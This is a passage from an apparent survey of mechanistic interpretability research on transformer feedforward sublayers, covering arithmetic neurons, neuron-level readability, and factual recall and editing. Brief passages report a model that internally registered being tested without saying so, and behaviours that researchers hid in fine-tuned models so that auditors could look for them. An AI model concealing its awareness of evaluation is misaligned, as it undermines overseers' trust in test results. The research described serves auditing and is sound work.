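The model has probably seen few of the splits often enough to learn a separate table entry for each, because the tokenizer normally keeps these words whole. Busigin and Pinter offer another argument against a lookup. When they multiplied the layer 1 feedforward output by factors from 0 to 4, the score changed smoothly. This is weak evidence, because they scaled the output after any matching had happened. The effect of a vector retrieved from a table would also change smoothly if the vector were scaled gradually.

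### Arithmetic

There are 500,500 ways to add two whole numbers, zero included, and get a result below 1,000. To give each problem its own neuron, a model would need far more neurons than it appears to use.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) located the arithmetic computation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by copying sublayer outputs between questions with different numbers. At the last token, copying the outputs of attention in the middle layers or of feedforward sublayers around layer 20 of 28 had a large effect on the model's answer.

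To see which outputs carried the answer, they also used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, an output should still matter if it carries the original numbers, but not if it carries only the answer. The later feedforward sublayers at the last token accounted for 4.4% of the total feedforward effect, down from 40.2%. The pattern across attention layers hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the end of the question, where late feedforward sublayers produce the result. When the model only had to copy a number from the prompt, the share was 8.7%, so these sublayers do more than output numbers.

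In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that about 200 neurons in each of the later feedforward sublayers of Llama 3 8B were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to simple properties of the problem, such as whether the first number was even or whether the result fell in a certain range. For 226 − 68, one active neuron favours results between 150 and 180. Suppose a second favours results between 140 and 165, and a third favours results ending in 8. Each neuron favours many wrong answers too, but 158 is the only result that all three favour.

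Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, using categories they had defined themselves. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of applicable rules, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

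The same kinds of neuron also seem to work when a problem is written differently. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, Python code and words. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in code or words but failed in symbols, they took the neurons that mattered in all three forms and copied their activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. However, these neurons are in layers where the answer is already emerging, so the copied activations may have supplied the answer itself. The result therefore supports a shared way of representing answers across the three forms better than it explains why the model failed.

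Feedforward neurons may do more than apply separate rules. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more coordinated calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in one feedforward sublayer, about 0.2% of the neurons in that sublayer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary additions from 95% to 24%, while setting all the sublayer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

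Each of the 28 neurons has an activation that repeats as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For most of these periods, the neurons that share a period T write into one plane, where the sum n appears as an angle:

angle = 360° × n / T

For 18 + 4, the period-10 neurons together point to 72°, which fits any number ending in 2, such as 2, 12 or 22. The period-20 neurons point to 36°, which fits 2, 22 and 42 but rules out 12. The answer comes from adding several value vectors within each plane and then combining the planes, and no single neuron has the answer as its value.

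Gating helps explain how a neuron can respond to a sum. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons match one of their two sets of input weights against the starting point and the other against the number to add. Each neuron then multiplies the two results, which combines information about both numbers.

The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that favours results ending in 8 implements a simple rule and also has a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a broader set of rules, and they studied four operations in four models. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, but they showed how the neurons' outputs fit together. On either account, the model calculates an answer from parts it reuses across many problems.

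### What would count as memory?

The key-value formula is another way of writing a matrix multiplication, so it holds for any weights, including random ones in an untrained model. It also fits functions that store no facts. Two neurons with keys 1 and −1, both with value 1, compute

max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

This is a key-value memory with two entries, but it only removes a minus sign. With enough neurons, a sum of this kind can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs.

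*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that the form is even less specific to feedforward sublayers. During training, gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding products of the inputs xₜ that it received and error signals eₜ. If W₀ is the matrix before training and eₜ includes the learning rate, the trained matrix computes

xW = xW₀ + Σₜ (x · xₜ) eₜ

The sum is a key-value memory whose keys are past inputs and whose values are error signals. The same equation applies to the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention head, so this form can't be what makes feedforward sublayers a memory.

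The feedforward sublayers' large share of a model's parameters shows how much they could store, but it does not show what they store after training either. In *Locas*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the feedforward sublayer as a soft look-up table and infer from this share that most memorization capacity lies there. Their experiments show that a feedforward network can serve as a memory. They attached a small extra network to a model and trained it while the model processed a long book, and it retained useful information from passages that were no longer in the input.

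The claim that feedforward sublayers store facts goes beyond the formula. It means that particular weights hold an association the model could not work out otherwise, such as a person's birthplace. Changing those weights should then change that fact but not similar ones. The arithmetic neurons don't fit this description. Training did store something in them, which Nikankin and colleagues call memorized heuristics, but a rule for results between 150 and 180 applies to about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000. A birthplace is a better candidate for a stored entry because no general rule would produce it.

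## Can a feedforward sublayer be read neuron by neuron?

A neuron looks like a convenient unit for explaining a feedforward sublayer. Its activation is a single number, and it always writes along the same direction, so listing what each neuron responds to and writes would describe the whole sublayer. By 2023 many interpretability researchers had given up on making such a list because most neurons seemed to make no sense individually. In 2025 and 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to describe than expected. It is less clear whether describing neurons one by one can explain how a model does anything complicated.

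### The case against neurons in 2023

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tried to describe neurons in 2023, with poor results. Cammarata recalls both attempts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater had no hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project, which Cammarata had started, used a language model to explain neurons and counted about 1.7% of them as interpretable by its most generous measure.

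*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists further reasons why researchers turned away from neurons. The same neuron could get different descriptions depending on the dataset used to describe it. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons.

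Superposition may explain the confusing neurons. If it does, the features that share a neuron need not be related, and researchers have to separate them with a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder before studying anything else.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one explanation for it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, French text along (0.6, 0.8) and legal text along (0.8, −0.6). The model has as many neurons as features, and the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. But the first neuron still responds to both French and legal text. Evidence against superposition therefore doesn't prove that each neuron responds to only one feature.

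Learned features also captured a model's activations imperfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an informal series of comments, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a model's residual vectors with reconstructions from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. By this estimate, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

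### Neurons on tests designed for learned features

Ye and colleagues noticed that few studies had compared learned features with the model's own neurons. They tested both with SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for sparse autoencoders, treating each neuron as if it were a learned feature. Neurons and sparse autoencoders scored in a similar range across eight measures. The researchers also inspected features by hand and found recognizable concepts about as easily in either set.

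One of the measures is sparse probing. A simple classifier learns to recognize a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations, and the score is its accuracy on new text. These are the results for a middle layer of two models:

| Units tested | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
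| Ten most active neurons only | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The model in the last row has random weights and has learned nothing, yet it scores only slightly below the trained neurons and above the ten most active neurons. Even a random network gives different words different activations, and the classifier probably uses these differences. Most of each score therefore doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The spread that Ye and colleagues report around each score is also larger than most of the differences in the table.

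The same caution applies to a test on which neurons beat sparse autoencoders. The absorption score measures how many features a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is split across, and lower is better. In Gemma 2 2B, the sparse autoencoder scored 0.087 and the neurons 0.000. The random model scored 0.007, so a low score is evidently possible without meaningful units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods across the field, including sparse autoencoders, probing classifiers and even causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

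Ye and colleagues also compared transcoder features with the neurons the transcoders were meant to explain. Most of the features had no similar neuron in the original sublayer, and the researchers suggest that transcoders may produce features that the sublayer doesn't have. But if a sublayer spreads one feature over several neurons, an accurate transcoder feature wouldn't resemble any single neuron either. The mismatch shows that the two methods divide the computation differently, but not which division is better.

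### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University instead used interventions to look for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

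For each of four sentence types, the researchers scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model's preference for the right verb stayed almost intact when only those neurons worked normally, and nearly vanished when only those neurons were fixed.

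Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had measured the sublayer's output instead of its neurons' activations. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 3 has output weights (1, −2, 1, 2). It adds (3, −6, 3, 6) to the residual stream, so a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four to include that one neuron's contribution. Each coordinate also contains contributions from every other neuron. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors individual neurons over output coordinates as units of computation. When Arora and colleagues measured activations before the output matrix, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

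The remaining gap came from the way they scored neurons. Their score estimates how much a neuron contributes to the difference between two sentences:

score = (activation on sentence 1 − activation on sentence 2) × ∂m / ∂activation

Here m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. An older method averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences, which is slow and noisy. Arora and colleagues instead held the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the activation function at their values for that text, and calculated the gradient once. With this method, called RelP, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers used these simplifications only to choose the neurons, and tested each circuit in the original model.

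The figure of 200 applies to a narrow task. Fixing a neuron at its average over such sentences preserves what they have in common, including that they are in English and that a verb comes next. The count also leaves out attention, which has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The experiment shows that neurons can isolate a specific distinction as well as learned features can.

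Arora and colleagues also tried a question that takes two steps, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represented individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing the neurons' activations. Other researchers had found a similar sequence of steps using cross-layer transcoders.

### What counts as one function?

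Cammarata makes the boldest claim for reading neurons individually. In a gated sublayer, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the figures as rough and the argument as a working hypothesis.

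The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends what it responds to. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied famous examples of polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable when he first studied it. After he changed the architecture, but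 not the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made the original layer hard to interpret, but it doesn't establish the same for language models.

The figures for language models are harder to interpret because they depend on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose supposedly unrelated activations often occurred just before the word "boat". The neuron looked polysemantic because the software used only the preceding text and missed the connection. But a person with enough freedom to look for connections can relate almost any two things, and Geva and colleagues' annotators found some themes even in random value vectors. The 90% also isn't directly comparable with the figures from 2023, because the models and the rating methods differed.

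In a November 2026 blog post on work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reduced this ambiguity by looking at what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron has two functions rather than the single function of promoting "John".

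Shone and Dunlap read what neurons write using the Jacobian lens (J-lens). A Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts gives one matrix per layer, which translates an internal vector into the concepts it tends to promote. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, which counters the objection that each layer represents concepts in its own way.

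The 1% figure is only as reliable as the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions add a lot of noise to the average, and their improved version filters misleading tokens out of the readings. The figure also covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so a neuron that serves different purposes in different texts could still pass this test.

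In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each of a neuron's strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar activations into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

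Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values in the model with the predicted ones. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the ablation loss that such a replacement could recover. For example, if ablating the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the predicted values would recover about 0.006.

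In the third test, text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague or accidental label would be unlikely to produce such text, so these tests are better evidence than a person's judgement that a neuron "makes sense". However, they cover only one model, and the people who ran them work for a company with a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

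### What do weak activations carry?

Neurons are easiest to describe when their activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations are more varied. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to people and objects connected with him, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weak activations therefore makes a neuron seem to have more functions, although the additional ones are often related to the main one.

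Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for each token. The zeroed neurons varied between tokens, since a neuron that is weak on one token can be strong on another. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

A 2.9% rise in loss, for example from 2.00 to 2.06, may matter more than it sounds. Bushnaq argued, in discussing sparse autoencoders, that a given rise in loss matters more when the loss is already low, because good models need much more computing power for small improvements. The same argument applies to ablated neurons.

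The percentage also depends on the model. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an informal post with a longer paper behind it, measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The total was much higher in larger dense models, which have no separate experts:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
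|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. Both trends are compatible with readable neurons. Cammarata expects larger networks to split a general "car" neuron into neurons for specific cars. If so, any one text could involve more neurons, each with a narrower meaning. But a complete explanation of one prediction would get longer as models grow.

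inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons compete in a single ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to a narrow range of tokens largely because the router had already sorted those tokens. When the group sorted tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

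These ablations measure how much weak activations contribute in total, but not what they contribute. Weak activations could make many small adjustments in the direction of a neuron's main function. They could also carry information that is only present in a combination of neurons, which no description of a single neuron would reveal.

### Facts across many neurons

Shone and Dunlap studied how Llama 3.1 8B recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which confirmed the old objection that facts are spread out. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several separate paths to the answer. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

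Their result makes it unlikely that a typical fact has a single neuron of its own. It is weaker evidence that a researcher could find an unknown fact by reading neurons, because many concepts are related to any given fact, and the relevant ones are easier to recognize when the researcher already knows the answer.

Spreading facts over several paths also makes them hard to remove. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

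### Do readable neurons explain complex behaviour?

Before Goodfire published its technical study, several researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changed much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. This can only be a rough estimate, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model someone understands. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped introduce transcoders for language models, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

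Describing neurons one at a time can miss what they calculate together. For example, one of the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied responds to sums with a period of 10, but knowing this doesn't reveal the calculation that the whole group carries out. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Another objection is that a description can predict a neuron's activations well on ordinary text and still miss a rare function that matters in an unusual situation, much as the tornado mode is easy to miss in the Colorado neuron. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), an informal post, points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen.

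Neurons have still helped with some complicated questions. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models. In such a comparison, the auditor needs to find only the neurons that changed and doesn't have to explain the rest of the model.

### The case for learned features

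Neurons exist only in the hidden stage of a feedforward sublayer. The residual stream and the outputs of attention heads have no comparable units, and their individual coordinates are arbitrary. To learn what the model represents there, researchers have to find meaningful directions or use some other learned method. Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave out how the heads compute their attention patterns.

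Learned methods have already proved useful on the residual stream of a commercial model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy learns to reconstruct the vector from those words. Anthropic used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. Because the descriptions are sentences rather than sparse features, this success supports learned tools in general more than it supports sparse autoencoders.

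Learned units can also summarize neurons that work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. If a language model needs 286,000 neurons to predict one token, a person can't read them all, so some method has to group them. A transcoder feature that resembles no single neuron may usefully summarize many, as long as the original neurons have the effect the feature predicts.

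The advantage of training a separate tool depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and using them required no extra training or labelled data.

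## Where are facts stored, and which parts retrieve them?

Researchers mainly use facts about particular people and places to test whether feedforward sublayers store knowledge and attention retrieves it. They usually split such a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject is Angela Merkel, the relation is "mother tongue" and the answer is "German". Her German-sounding name offers a clue, but most such answers don't follow a general rule.

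### Three stages of recall

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the Merkel prompt to describe the account that most earlier studies share. Early attention sublayers gather information from the name's tokens into its last token. Feedforward sublayers then enrich that token by adding properties of Merkel to the residual stream there. Finally, attention heads at the last token of the prompt, "is", use the relation to pick out "German" from those properties.

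Much of the evidence for enrichment and the final step comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). Using about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 XL knew and a similar number that GPT-J knew, they blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to chosen earlier positions, several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

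Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token to see what information it carries. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The average share of tokens that matched rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting ten consecutive early feedforward sublayers to zero at that position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. Early feedforward sublayers therefore supply most of the enrichment, although this measure includes any related word, not just the correct answer to the prompt.

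Attention sublayers do most of the final step, extracting the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention sublayer produced an output whose top token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for feedforward sublayers. In the attention cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were selecting it and not just copying the strongest property. They also depended on the enriched vector, since replacing it with the subject's vectors from early layers made such outputs up to 50% less frequent.

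Word order may change how much selection the model needs to do. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model processes the subject before it reaches the relation, so it has to load many properties, any of which might be needed. In the Merkel prompt, "mother tongue" comes before the name, and the name's last token can attend to it, so the model could begin to favour languages before it reaches "is".

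### Tracing a fact

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already singled out the subject's last token. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
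3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

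Meng and colleagues also restored the residual vector while holding that token's feedforward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had little effect, so those vectors matter mainly because later feedforward sublayers act on them. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not reduce the effect in this way. The researchers proposed that feedforward sublayers in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

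These experiments show that feedforward sublayers are essential at the subject's last token, but they may not always be recalling a fact there. Because the noise damages the name itself, a restored output could help just by identifying the subject. Busigin and Pinter's work shows that early feedforward sublayers do help assemble words from fragments.

The pattern may also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the original pattern, but in small Qwen-based models, early attention outputs had a larger effect than feedforward outputs. In a second test, however, holding those attention outputs at their noisy values barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues consider that test too weak and rely on a third, in which they set several sublayers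 to zero and again found that attention mattered more. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that attention stores the facts in these models, because early attention also gathers the tokens of the subject's name, and the model must identify the subject before it can recall facts about it.

### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters the output matrix W₂ of one feedforward sublayer. They treat the neuron activations at the subject's last token as one combined key, unlike the view in which each neuron has its own key and value.

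The method first averages these activations over several texts that end with the subject, which gives a key k. It then searches for an output vector v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k produces v:

W₂′ = W₂ + (kC⁻¹)ᵀ(v − kW₂) / (kC⁻¹kᵀ)

C records how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text, and the method uses it to limit damage to other memories. Multiplying both sides by k gives kW₂′ = v. For another subject with activations k′, the output moves by the same vector, v − kW₂, multiplied by

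(k′C⁻¹kᵀ) / (kC⁻¹kᵀ)

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k = (2, 1). A subject with activations (1, −2) is unaffected, because that vector is perpendicular to k. A subject with activations (1, 1) receives 3/5 of the change. An edit can therefore affect other subjects with similar activations.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, how often it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

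| Model | New answer preferred | After rewording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. However, edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

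The edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the feedforward sublayers there store the facts.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this agreement for each fact separately instead of comparing averages. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

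Rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.01 to 0.99 scores 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99.

In GPT-J, tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well an edit at that layer would change the fact. At layer 6, the layer usually chosen for edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if tracing finds where facts are stored and facts are easiest to change there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

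ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But the result did not depend on ROME. Across the four editing methods and five kinds of edit that Hase and colleagues tried, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

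Tracing and editing may measure different things. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. One edited layer may outweigh the others. If five layers each add 2 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit elsewhere that adds 12 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer without changing those five layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited weights held the original fact.

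This removes one of the two arguments that facts are stored in particular feedforward sublayers. The tracing results still stand, and Hase and colleagues accept that those results showed the subject's last token is important.

### Facts in attention heads

The heads that select an answer may also contain part of the fact. Geva and colleagues examined heads in the sublayers that produced the answer. They multiplied the embedding of each subject token by a head's VO matrix and compared the result with the embeddings of all other tokens. In 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the right answer among its top ten tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these subject-answer pairings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and some of the heads that appeared most often encoded hundreds of pairings.

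So a head's weights can hold part of a fact, even without a feedforward sublayer first enriching the subject. The calculation is approximate, because in a real run the head's input is the enriched vector, not the embedding. It also doesn't show whether a model would still produce the fact without that head.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined how heads combine to produce an answer, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They calculated a separate vote for each position that a head reads, which let them distinguish three kinds of head:

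- Subject heads get their votes for the answer mostly from the subject's tokens. For the Colosseum, they may favour "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads get them mostly from the relation's tokens. After "is in the country of", they favour many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads get substantial votes from both.

The feedforward sublayers at the last token add a fourth set of votes. In this experiment, they favoured many answers of the right type, such as countries, but did not prefer the correct one. No set of votes needs to settle the answer alone, as this example with invented logits shows:

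| Source of votes | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedforward sublayers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The subject heads raise the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads and feedforward sublayers raise the scores of both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets the highest total because it is the only one of the three that both groups raise.

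Other observations support this additive account. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score for "basketball", which is true of Jordan but irrelevant. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the main relation heads, the model did no worse on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject. One subject head extracted basketball but no other sport, so even reading an enriched vector can involve quite specific knowledge.

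The account covers a small, handwritten set of facts, and it measures direct contributions to the output only at the prompt's last token. The feedforward sublayers may have supplied the crucial property earlier, at the subject's last token. But where the model produces its answer, attention supplies the information that distinguishes Italy from Spain, and the feedforward sublayers mainly supply the category.

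### Both sublayers promote and suppress answers

A model that lists several answers must recall them and avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They studied only the lists in which all three answers were correct.

In the middle layers, attention at the last token mostly copied the subject's name. The feedforward sublayers then raised the logits of all three answers, including any the model had already given, much more strongly than attention did. From about layer 28, attention lowered the logits of earlier answers, much as GPT-2's copy-suppression head does. The feedforward sublayers also lowered them, although they cannot access earlier tokens directly. Yan and Jia blocked attention to those tokens to see how the feedforward outputs changed,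 and concluded that the feedforward sublayers amplify a signal that attention brings.

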